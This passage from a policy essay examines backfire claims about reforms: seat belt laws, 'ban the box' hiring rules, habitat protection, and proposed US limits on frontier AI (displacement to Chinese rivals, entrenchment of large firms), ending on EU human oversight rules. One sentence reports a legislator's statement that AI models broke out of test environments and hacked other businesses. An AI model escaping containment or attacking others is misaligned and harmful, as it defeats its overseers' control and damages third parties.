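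Cohen and Einav tested Peltzman's mechanism directly by looking at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Seat belts don't protect people outside the car, but careless driving endangers them, so if belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav found no significant support for this, and total traffic deaths fell, which is evidence against futility as well as backfire.

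The laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 4% to 6%. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) reproduced this result and added 22 years of data, up to 2019. During that time, 21 states strengthened their laws to let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. With the added data, these stronger laws were estimated to reduce deaths by 5% to 9%, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

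Cohen and Einav also found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than the federal road safety agency had estimated. Drivers may have become less careful, or the agency may have expected too much. Suppose engineers expect a law to save 1,000 lives and it saves 600. If their estimate was right, changes in driving prevented the law from saving another 400 lives, and the offset ratio is 0.4. If the law would have saved only 650 lives had drivers behaved exactly as before, the ratio is less than 0.1. The shortfall is 400 lives in both cases, so it doesn't show by itself that anyone drove differently. Showing that requires a separate measure of the response, such as pedestrian deaths.

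Some drivers probably take more risks when wearing seat belts, but this is balancing feedback, so it can cancel a driver's gain in safety but would not normally reverse it. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so a safety rule could in principle increase total deaths by endangering them. Peltzman did not find an increase in total deaths, and the later studies found little sign that pedestrians were in more danger.

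### Hiding criminal records from employers

Many American job applications ask applicants to tick a box if they have been convicted of a crime, and some employers reject everyone who ticks it. "Ban the box" laws forbid the question at this stage. Employers may still check later, for example after a first interview in New Jersey or after a conditional job offer in New York City. Supporters want to help people with records find work. Many also hope to reduce racial gaps in employment, because Black men are more likely to have a record.

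Critics fear that employers who can't see a criminal record will guess who has one. Interviews cost money, and an employer may not want to spend it on someone who will fail the background check. Young Black men without a record could then lose interviews because of their race. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by beliefs about the average member of a group. It is illegal in American hiring, but the law is hard to enforce. The critics' claim therefore meets two conditions for a backfire, since employers have a reason to respond this way and are able to do so.

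Agan and Starr (2016), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, measured employers' response to the bans by sending about 15,000 fictitious online applications to private employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after the bans took effect in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one from a white applicant and one from a similar Black applicant, and randomly gave some applicants a felony conviction. Employers that asked about criminal records were 62% more likely to call back an applicant who had no record.

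Before the bans, white applicants to the affected companies received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants, and afterwards they received 45% more. The gap might have grown for some other reason, such as a change in the local economy, so Agan and Starr also looked at companies that had never asked about records. The bans did not affect those companies, but an economic change would have. The gap grew by about four percentage points more at the affected companies than at the others. This design gives much better evidence of a response than the stories that clergymen sent to the Poor Law commissioners.

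The racial gap in callbacks can widen without Black applicants receiving fewer callbacks overall. Doleac and Hansen (2018) report in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"* that, after the bans, employers in the experiment called back Black applicants at a rate between the earlier rates for people with and without records, so those with a record gained while those without one lost.

Invented figures show how this can affect the total. Suppose employers used to call back 12% of applicants without a record and 8% of those with one, whatever their race. Under the ban, they call back 12% of all white applicants and 10% of all Black applicants. If 40% of the Black applicants have records, their overall rate falls from 10.4% to 10%. If 60% have records, it rises from 9.6% to 10%. In both cases, a gap opens between similar Black and white applicants. Agan and Starr assigned convictions at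 random, so their experiment doesn't measure how many real applicants have records. It also doesn't measure hiring, because the applicants were fictitious and couldn't be interviewed.

Doleac and Hansen studied actual employment, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households, to follow places that adopted bans at different times between 2004 and 2014. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the group most likely to have been in prison recently. After a ban, young Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to be working than they would otherwise have been, a fall of about 5%. The estimated fall for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, though this was less certain. White men's employment hardly changed.

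Several details fit the proposed mechanism. The harm to Black men was smaller where they made up more of the population, presumably because employers there could not easily avoid them. It was larger when unemployment was high and employers could be choosy. Older Black men, who are less likely to have left prison recently, became more likely to work.

But Agan and Starr's experiment may not explain Doleac and Hansen's results, because the two studies covered different employers. The experiment tested private companies that had to remove the question, while most of the bans that Doleac and Hansen studied applied only to government jobs. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) reports that only 3% of young men without a four-year degree lived under a ban on private employers in 2013, and only about 5% worked for state or local government. Most employers could still ask about records, so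 they had no new reason to guess who had one. Doleac and Hansen suggest that private companies copied the public sector, as Walmart and Target did, or that applicants with records wasted time applying for government jobs. Both are possible, but the callback experiment is not evidence for either.

Kaestner and Wang repeated the analysis with five more years of data. They found a similar fall of three to four points up to 2014, but for 2014 to 2019 they estimated a rise of two to three points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The tighter labour market in those years might explain the change, since employers who need workers are less able to discriminate.

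They think the early result was more likely a fluke. It came largely from bans that applied only to state government jobs, which appeared to reduce young Black men's employment by about ten percentage points. Only about 2% of their sample worked in such jobs, so even if all of those men had lost their jobs, employment would have fallen by only about two points. The effect was also concentrated in areas with few state employees and almost absent in areas with many, which is the opposite of what one would expect if state hiring were the cause.

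For the whole period from 2004 to 2019, Kaestner and Wang estimated a fall of about two points, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 4.6 points to a rise of about half a point, so it includes both zero and the 3.4-point fall that Doleac and Hansen estimated. Kaestner and Wang concluded that the bans had been neither beneficial nor harmful, but their figures for young Black men are too imprecise to support that. They partly acknowledge this when they warn that their analysis might miss small effects.

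The larger American Community Survey should help, but economists disagree about what it shows. Doleac and Hansen distrusted it because its employment question changed in 2008, but they reported that it still showed harm to young Black men from 2008 onwards. Anne Burton and David Wasser checked this in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), after correcting mistakes in the data about which places had bans. The result from the smaller survey hardly changed, but the larger one no longer showed any detectable effect.

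The two surveys now disagree by more than chance would easily explain. Burton and Wasser found no evidence that the gap came from differences in who was surveyed or how the answers were weighted. They point out that the larger survey has more power to detect an effect of the size the smaller one shows. If the harm was real, the larger survey should have found it. Its failure to do so is a good reason to doubt the original estimate, but doesn't identify what went wrong in the smaller survey.

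The choice of age group also matters. The National Employment Law Project, which supports these bans, published a letter from researchers who combined Doleac and Hansen's own estimates for different groups of Black men (NELP 2019). Weighted by population, the estimates implied a slight rise in employment among Black men aged 25 to 64. This rough calculation does not refute the finding about younger men, but a claim about Black men in general needs different evidence from a claim about those under 35.

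The bans' first goal was to help people with criminal records, and the evidence so far doesn't show whether they did. Kaestner and Wang review three studies of people known to have a record or to have been under the prison system's supervision. One found that bans made young adults with convictions four percentage points more likely to hold a public sector job, without reducing their other employment. A study of Seattle found no effect. A study of Massachusetts found that employment fell by two to three points, but it may already have been changing differently there before the law.

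We should also check whether a reform works the way its supporters expected. Supporters of ban-the-box policies hoped that employers would find it harder to reject applicants with criminal records after meeting them. But Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, found that these applicants were no more likely to pass the final background check after two bans took effect. A reform can fail in this way even if no one works against it.

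There is good evidence that some employers responded to the bans by treating Black applicants worse relative to white ones. The bans widened the gap in callbacks between Black and white applicants, which they were meant to narrow. The evidence that they reduced Black employment is much weaker, and there is some evidence that they helped people with convictions get government jobs.

In *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I*, the law professor Zatz argues that even if critics' data are right, they misplace the blame, because employers who use race as a substitute for a criminal record are breaking the law. This may be a reason to enforce discrimination law alongside a ban, but it can't settle whether the ban did harm, since an applicant loses the interview whoever is to blame.

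### Felling trees to keep woodpeckers away

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects the habitat of listed species, including on private land. One of these species, the red-cockaded woodpecker, nests in old living pines in the American South. A landowner whose pines attract the bird may lose the right to cut them. If the owner fells them before any woodpeckers arrive, the restriction never applies. Critics say the Act encourages landowners to destroy the habitat it is meant to save.

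The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael tested this in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), using records from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. If owners were trying to avoid the law, those with woodpeckers nearby should have been quickest to fell their trees, because the birds were most likely to spread to their land. Lueck and Michael found that the closer a plot was to woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to fell the trees, and the younger the trees were when felled.

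Woodpeckers live near old pines, so more of the timber around them is ready to sell. That could explain more felling, but not why owners were cutting younger trees. Lueck and Michael could therefore identify people with a financial reason to respond and the means to do so, and they measured the response.

This response could reverse a reform's intended effect, because owners who fear the restriction would fell their trees even if the Act had saved no birds. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends on how much habitat owners destroy and how much the Act protects.

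A hypothetical district has 1,000 acres of pine forest occupied by woodpeckers and another 3,000 acres nearby that they might colonise. Without the Act, owners would fell 400 of the occupied acres over ten years, and the Act prevents this. If fear of the rules leads owners to fell an extra 5% of the nearby forest, the district loses 150 acres and the offset ratio is about 0.4. If they fell an extra 15%, it loses 450 acres and the Act has backfired there. The break-even point is about 13%. These figures treat all acres as equal, although a forest where woodpeckers already live is probably worth more to them than one they might never reach.

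Even if the Act increased felling on private plots in North Carolina, that would not mean the whole Act had backfired. The Act also covers federal land, where many woodpeckers live and no private owner can fell trees to avoid it. It restricts hunting and trade, and it protects species whose habitat has no commercial value. The woodpecker has done fairly well. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, which moved it from "endangered" to "threatened" in 2024, counted about 7,800 groups of nesting trees, compared with about 1,470 in the late 1970s. But we don't know how many there would have been without the Act.

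Estimates for the Act as a whole depend heavily on how researchers answer that question. In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Noah Greenwald and colleagues estimated that it had prevented about 291 extinctions by assuming a rate at which listed species would have died out without protection. The assumption may be reasonable, but nobody observed what would have happened without protection, and a lower assumed rate would give a smaller number.

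Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina instead compared listed species with similar unlisted ones in *The effectiveness of the US endangered species act* (2007). Listed species tended to improve if the government spent substantial money on their recovery. Without that money, listing was on average harmful. This is closer to a demonstrated backfire than anything in the other three cases, because it is an estimate of the net effect and the estimate is negative.

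The result for unfunded species has two main explanations. Landowners may have destroyed habitat, as they did in North Carolina, while the government did too little to make up for it. Or the listed species may already have been in deeper trouble than their unlisted counterparts, in ways the data did not capture, and would have declined faster anyway. Lueck and Michael's evidence makes the first explanation more plausible, but it covers one bird in one state. To choose between them, researchers would need to know whether unfunded species did worst where private owners had the most to lose from a listing.

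## Limits on AI development: do they hand power to rivals and large firms?

None of the main American proposals to limit AI development is law yet, so researchers can't observe how people respond to them, as they could in the studies of poor relief, seat belts, criminal records and woodpeckers. Critics mostly make two predictions, and there is evidence on parts of each. The displacement claim is that restraint will move development to less careful developers. The entrenchment claim is that the cost of complying will concentrate power in the largest companies.

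### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a company could do without permission.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July version, which Trahan later revised, would have required the largest developers to hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously. It would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would have lapsed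 after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system in which companies need approval before they release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, a critic of the bill should compare it with the present informal controls, not with an unregulated market.

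The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other inputs go into them, and so could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

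Requiring approval and slowing development affect a company's lead differently. If approval takes a month and the company keeps working in the meantime, each model comes out a month later than it would have, but the delay does not grow. If a law halves the company's rate of improvement, then every two months the company falls another month behind where it would have been.

### What the opponents predict

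Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, so most opponents on record were objecting to earlier proposals or to AI regulation in general. Their most common objection is a jeopardy claim. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could hinder US competitiveness, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the administration has also opposed state laws on frontier AI because of their "chilling effects" on development.

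A thriving industry and a competitive lead are both valuable, but a law meant to preserve human influence can succeed even if it somewhat reduces both. As with Mike Johnson's warning about a moratorium, these objections become perversity claims only if the lost growth or competitiveness would itself reduce people's influence. Slower growth can also be a sign that the law is working. Suppose national income is 2% lower after five years because companies have replaced fewer workers. If people keep their influence partly because institutions need their labour, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, income is lower because the law is helping to preserve that influence.

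Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, made the opposite argument for a bill that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, meaning that people let a technology spread once they trust the controls on it. Reformers often answer a jeopardy claim this way, by arguing that two good things support each other. Beall may be right about customers' trust, but his argument doesn't show what a foreign competitor would do.

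Futility claims are rarer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) came close to one when it called rules based on individual models "decidedly suboptimal", because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software. A regulator could approve every model and still miss what a company builds with them. But "suboptimal" only means such rules would achieve less than better-designed ones.

Leavy's headline about "a gift to China" and Amodei's warning about authoritarian states could each be a jeopardy or a perversity claim, depending on the goal of the slowdown.

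Vance also said in Paris that restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators and said that the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. These entrenchment claims are jeopardy claims if a law is meant to prevent accidents, but perversity claims if it is meant to stop people losing influence to AI systems and the companies that own them, because two or three companies controlling the market would be one form of that loss.

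### Would less careful developers take over?

A testable version of the displacement claim would be: "If Congress passes a law that halves the rate at which American companies improve their models, less accountable developers will take the lead, and as a result people will have less influence over the economy and the state in three years than they would have had without the law."

For a limit on American AI development to backfire in this way, other developers must be able to take over the work that American companies stop doing, and they must do so because of the law. Chinese companies will build powerful AI whether or not Congress acts, so a critic can count only the additional progress that the law causes. That additional progress must also do more damage than the law prevents.

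If equally careful developers took over all the work, the law would be futile. For it to backfire, either the new developers would have to create more danger each month than the companies they replaced, or the law would have to speed them up by more than it slowed American companies. This could happen because rivals would be responding to the slowdown itself, and would have the same reason to press ahead even if the law had preserved no human influence. In this respect they resemble the landowners who felled their pines more than drivers who take risks because a seat belt protects them.

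Critics usually worry that development will move to China, but it can also move to American companies too small for the law to cover. A company that needs a licence only to release a model can also avoid the requirement by training one and using it internally. This is a serious gap if the danger is that AI systems replace people inside powerful organisations. The SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, as did the emergency powers in the July FRONTIER Act.

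There is little evidence on whether the developers who took over would be less careful. One reason to think they would be is that the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. But the American companies are a poor standard of care. Rep. Sara Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing out that these companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other businesses (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The displacement claim depends on the difference in care between the two groups, which nobody has measured.

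### How close the followers are

We know more about how quickly rivals could catch up. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

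Followers have been this close for some time. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were 71, 130 and 95 days behind when developers published their weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. That gap then grew daily, as it does until somebody releases a better open model. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro before they could download it. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying it through Moonshot's paid service on 23 October, 52 days after the release of the proprietary model it matched.

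The gap looks different when we measure it in points. Willison reported that Kimi scored 55 on a related index in October, against 58 for the leading model. By early December it was 11 or 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap grew because American companies had released better models, not because Kimi had become worse. A critic could accurately quote the October figure, and a supporter the December one, without describing the usual gap.

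These figures have other limits. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects what people found hard when they wrote it. Raschka chose an index designed to compare models over time, which reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The American lead could therefore be longer than three months, though Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

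If American companies lead by roughly three months, a rule that delayed each release by 30 days would leave them about two months ahead. If the followers kept their speed, they would catch up after three months of a complete pause, or after six months if American companies slowed to half speed.

Catching up is easier than pulling ahead, though, because a follower knows that its target is achievable and can often study a model that has achieved it. A leader has to experiment to find what works, which takes computing power. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) concedes that Chinese developers are at a disadvantage in computing power and money, and the United States restricts their access to advanced chips.

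It is hard to tell how large that disadvantage is, partly because Chinese companies can get some American chips despite the restrictions. Hashim and colleagues describe congressional hearings in December about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive said he had not known about the diversion. Still, a chip shortage is a good reason to doubt that Chinese companies would keep their present speed after catching up.

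### How far followers learn from leaders

Distillation is the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, including papers, patents and company disclosures, and found increasingly sophisticated methods for distilling American models. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

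Reuters pointed out that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales to China. This is a futility argument about chip controls, but distillation also helps the case for a slowdown. If Chinese companies rely on American models, they will slow down when American companies do, because they will have less to learn from. If they relied entirely on American models, they could not overtake the American companies.

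Chinese developers went through something like a test of this in the autumn of 2026. She Zongming writes that American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and that Chinese companies then released no flagship model for more than two months. Some people concluded that the Americans had blocked Chinese companies from catching up. In late October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was clearly better than Kimi K3. She Zongming calls this the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend wholly on distillation. Moonshot had earlier said that the gains in Kimi K3 came from its own changes to the model's design.

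The new model refutes the extreme version of the idea. It is weaker evidence of how much Chinese companies depend on American models, because Moonshot may have collected useful outputs before the defences improved, or found ways round them. The two quiet months are also ambiguous, since companies often go that long without a major release. On this evidence, Chinese developers depend on American models for some of their progress but can make some without them. The displacement claim depends on how much of their progress requires American models, which we don't know.

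American defences against distillation slow the followers down immediately. But followers who have learned to manage without American models would lose less from a later American slowdown, so that slowdown would be more likely to backfire. Chip controls may have a similar effect if they lead China to build up its own chip industry. A government that wants to be able to slow down safely later therefore has some reason to care how its rivals make progress, as well as how fast.

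### When a slowdown would backfire

Suppose a law halves the rate of progress at American companies for three years, so they make 18 months less progress. If we count the influence that people lose through each month of American progress as one point, the law's direct benefit, D, is 18 points.

Customers, investors and researchers then move to Chinese companies, which use the extra resources to make nine months more progress. But these companies have weaker American models to learn from, which slows them by five months, so their net gain is four months. If each month of their progress does three times as much damage as a month of American progress, because they and their government are less accountable, the loss, S, is 4 × 3 = 12 points. The offset ratio is 12/18, or about 0.67, so a third of the benefit remains.

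If Chinese companies are more independent and lose only two months, their net gain is seven months, S is 21 points, and the offset ratio is about 1.17, so the law backfires. The break-even point is a net gain of six months, so with these numbers the law does some good only if the loss of American models sets the followers back more than three months.

The result depends just as much on how harmful Chinese progress is assumed to be. If it is only twice as harmful as American progress, the slowdown is futile at worst, even if followers lose nothing by it, since 9 × 2 = 18. If the two are equally harmful, at least half the benefit remains in every version of the example. Critics who say that a slowdown will backfire should therefore state how much more dangerous they think the rivals are.

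Counting months in this way leaves out whether the American lead runs out, which matters a great deal to Amodei. That is the deciding question if most of the harm comes from an authoritarian state reaching some level of AI first. If the lead is three months and American companies slow to half speed, followers who keep their full speed draw level in six months, and followers who keep three quarters of it take a year. Followers who also fall to half speed never draw level. A three-year slowdown would therefore be safe only if the followers depended heavily on American progress, but a slowdown of a few months would be safe in all three cases.

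### What an agreement with China would change

A US–China agreement would remove much of the reason to expect displacement. In the example with independent followers, if the agreement only stopped Chinese companies from making the extra nine months of progress, they would still lose the two months that come from having weaker American models to learn from. At three points a month, that loss would add 6 points to the law's benefit. The offset ratio would become −0.33, which means that responses to the law would increase its benefit. An agreement that also slowed Chinese companies directly would add much more.

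China might cheat, but with these numbers the law would backfire only if Chinese companies secretly gained more than eight months. Inspectors could probably detect the new data centres needed for a gain that large, but they would find it harder to detect a better training method or a large collection of outputs from American models. The agreement would also leave out developers in other countries, who could start from existing open-weight models.

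In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites their statement in support of a bill to monitor AI that improves itself. The statement asks for an international effort, so it does not endorse an American slowdown without one. The two governments have discussed AI but have not announced any limits on its development.

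Without an agreement, the case against a long slowdown is serious. The best Chinese model is about three months behind by one measure, and its developer improved it despite new American defences. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, nobody can take them back. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a rival with enough chips might also keep improving its models even with no one to copy.

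Supporters can answer that the followers are short of chips and still learn from American models. Supporters can also design a slowdown that ends if the followers get too close, as Lifland proposed. That design reduces the damage from a wrong guess about China, but only if someone notices a rival's private progress in time.

The displacement claim is therefore a weak objection to requiring approval before release, as long as approval takes weeks and not many months. It is a plausible objection to a long slowdown by the United States alone, because rivals are close enough to respond, but nobody has shown that their response would do more harm than the slowdown prevented. These conclusions may also change before the strictest proposal could take effect, since that would take 18 months, about six times the lag that Raschka measured.

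### Do the rules protect the largest companies?

The entrenchment claim starts from the fact that much of the cost of following a rule is fixed. A company needs lawyers, auditors and security staff whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 40% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, but 0.1% for one with $20 billion. If small companies give up or sell to large ones, customers have fewer alternatives and the remaining companies have more influence over the government.

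The best-studied case of this kind is Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations handle personal data since May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied its effect on the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect.

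A week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the European Union. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17% on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. Most of the increase came from companies that used personal data, and from the growing shares of Google and Facebook.

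The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, as websites went back to using more suppliers. It lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. The study partly supports both sides. Critics were right that a rule could favour the largest companies, even ones its supporters hoped to restrain. But anyone who stopped collecting data in the summer would have greatly overestimated the lasting effect.

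Market concentration can rise even when the largest company shrinks. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) and found that all the suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less. Suppose a supplier serves 40 of 100 websites before a rule, and 38 of the 85 that still use any supplier afterwards. Its share has risen from 40% to about 45%, although it has fewer customers and collects data from fewer websites. Whether it has gained power depends on whether we are worried about its strength against competitors or its influence over the public.

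The effect on new products may have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied about four million apps in Google's online store. They estimated that the regulation drove about a third of them out and halved the number of new ones. Many of the apps that left had few users, so they made up less than a third of app use. But a newcomer that never launches can't grow into a rival, and today's market shares would not show that loss.

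### How far the European evidence carries over

The GDPR applied to organisations of almost every size, whereas the American bills target a few companies that already spend enormous sums. In the July FRONTIER Act, the duty to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit applied only to developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 6% of that spending for the smallest company covered, and 0.6% for one that spent $10 billion over the same period. Either company could save far more by finding a cheaper way to train models than by avoiding these duties. The price of computing power keeps far more competitors out of this part of the market than audit fees would.

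The European results are more relevant to rules that affect customers. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because they were unsure who would be liable if a supplier broke the law. A hospital choosing an AI system might likewise prefer a large developer that could pay for lawyers and insurance. The Carnegie Endowment makes the related point that rules on how people use AI can burden developers indirectly, by deterring customers from adopting it.

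The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. This would give every developer a reason to be careful, but a large company can survive a damages claim that would ruin a small one. Liability might also discourage American companies from publishing model weights, since they would have little control over what users did with them. Customers who wanted an open model would then have more reason to choose a Chinese one, so the rule could somewhat entrench large firms and also shift some business to Chinese rivals.

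Licensing can also entrench companies through politics. Companies that need a licence have a strong interest in who grants it, and large ones can afford to lobby. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, was glad that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation", which would alarm someone who shares Sacks's suspicions. But Hashim reported that the bill Anthropic circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. If Anthropic expected strict rules to cripple its competitors, it had a reason to ask for stricter ones. This suggests that a large company may want regulation in general while resisting the rules that would burden it most. It is only one company and one draft, though, and a company's interest is weak evidence about what a law will do.

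Supporters of regulation can also point out that the leading companies already decide what is safe enough to release, with little outside scrutiny. This weakens the entrenchment claim, which is strongest if the alternative to a new law is an open market in which anyone can challenge those companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Such a law would take a power away from the largest companies even if it slightly raised their market share. Whether they lost influence overall would depend on whether the regulator stayed independent of them.

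### Exempting small developers

The usual reply to the entrenchment claim is to exempt small companies. According to Capitol Releases, Representative Franklin, who supported the July FRONTIER Act, said that it focused on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and left start-ups alone. The bill set its requirements in steps. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report serious safety incidents and publish a report on the model. The audit requirement began at the $1 billion level. Continuous outside assessment applied only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

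Steps like these greatly weaken the entrenchment claim, because they put the heaviest duties on the companies that critics expect to benefit. They can still discourage a company just below a threshold from growing past it. A company that has spent $950 million might delay its next project to avoid the audit, which would help the leaders keep their position. Steep increases in cost discourage growth more than gradual ones do.

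Exemptions also make displacement easier. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could spend billions and avoid the audit because it would not have $50 million in revenue. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier federal draft from June did not count a company as a frontier developer at all unless it had that much revenue. A company could also use distillation or a more efficient training method to build a capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The July FRONTIER Act let the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them, so the regulator could not have extended the rules to a small company that turned out to be dangerous.

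Legislators therefore have to balance the two risks, because a higher threshold protects more small companies but also leaves more places for risky development to go. They could reduce this conflict by basing a developer's duties on what its models can do and using public money to test small developers' models. The fixed cost would then no longer keep newcomers out, but someone would still have to find out which small companies had dangerous models.

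None of the three bills, in their latest versions, would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". A company that operates nationally may therefore have to follow several sets of rules, which is easier for a company with a large legal department. This is a reasonable argument for making the rules similar, but it has no bearing on how strict they should be.

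The claim that regulation entrenches large companies is probably right, at least at first, about a broad law that puts the same fixed costs on everyone. It is much weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, and the European studies don't show that such rules would increase those companies' power. Licensing and liability deserve more suspicion than audits, because a regulator can favour companies it knows when it grants licences, and customers can favour companies that can pay damages. To show that a particular bill would backfire, a critic would still have to compare the influence people would lose to larger companies with the influence the bill would preserve, and nobody has done so yet.

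## Human oversight rules and income support: do they deepen dependence?

Human oversight rules and income support try to protect people's position as AI spreads, whereas licensing and slowdowns restrain the companies that build it. Critics say oversight rules and income support would deepen the dependence they are meant to relieve, because reviewers would come to rely on the AI they are supposed to check, and citizens would come to rely on whoever controls the payments.

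Gradual disempowerment is a loss of influence, but most of the evidence is about other outcomes. Experiments on oversight usually measure accuracy, and cash trials usually measure work and income. People have influence over a decision if it would change when they wanted a different outcome. A reviewer who wrongly overrules an AI system has influence but lowers accuracy, and a family on a generous state payment may have a good income but no influence over the government that pays it.

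### What European law asks of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. *Article 14* of the Act says overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. If a system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

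These duties do not apply yet. In 2026, legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. They did so partly because the technical standards were late. For now, evidence about whether Article 14 will backfire has to come from experiments and similar rules.

### From deference to blame

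Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and made the fullest version of the backfire claim. People are bad at spotting an algorithm's errors, so they often defer to it when they shouldn't. An oversight rule still reassures the public, which makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial systems. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can then blame a reviewer who had little real control. Green calls this a perverse effect, but he does not want to remove people from these decisions.

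Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, makes a simpler point about comparison. Showing that AI is unreliable is not enough to justify human oversight, because a person might do no better. Zhang adds that too much human intervention can "backfire", and gives the example of Google's Gemini chatbot, which produced pictures of black Vikings and a female pope after people had trained it to be more inclusive. But those people were shaping a model, not reviewing its decisions, so the example says little about Article 14. (Zhang also cites Green for the finding that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which is the assumption Green rejects.)

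A reviewer's deference alone could only make an oversight rule futile. If the reviewer approves everything, the decisions are the same as they would be without one, and the employer has wasted a salary. To reduce people's influence, the rule has to cause some separate harm, most likely by making automation respectable, so that agencies automate more.

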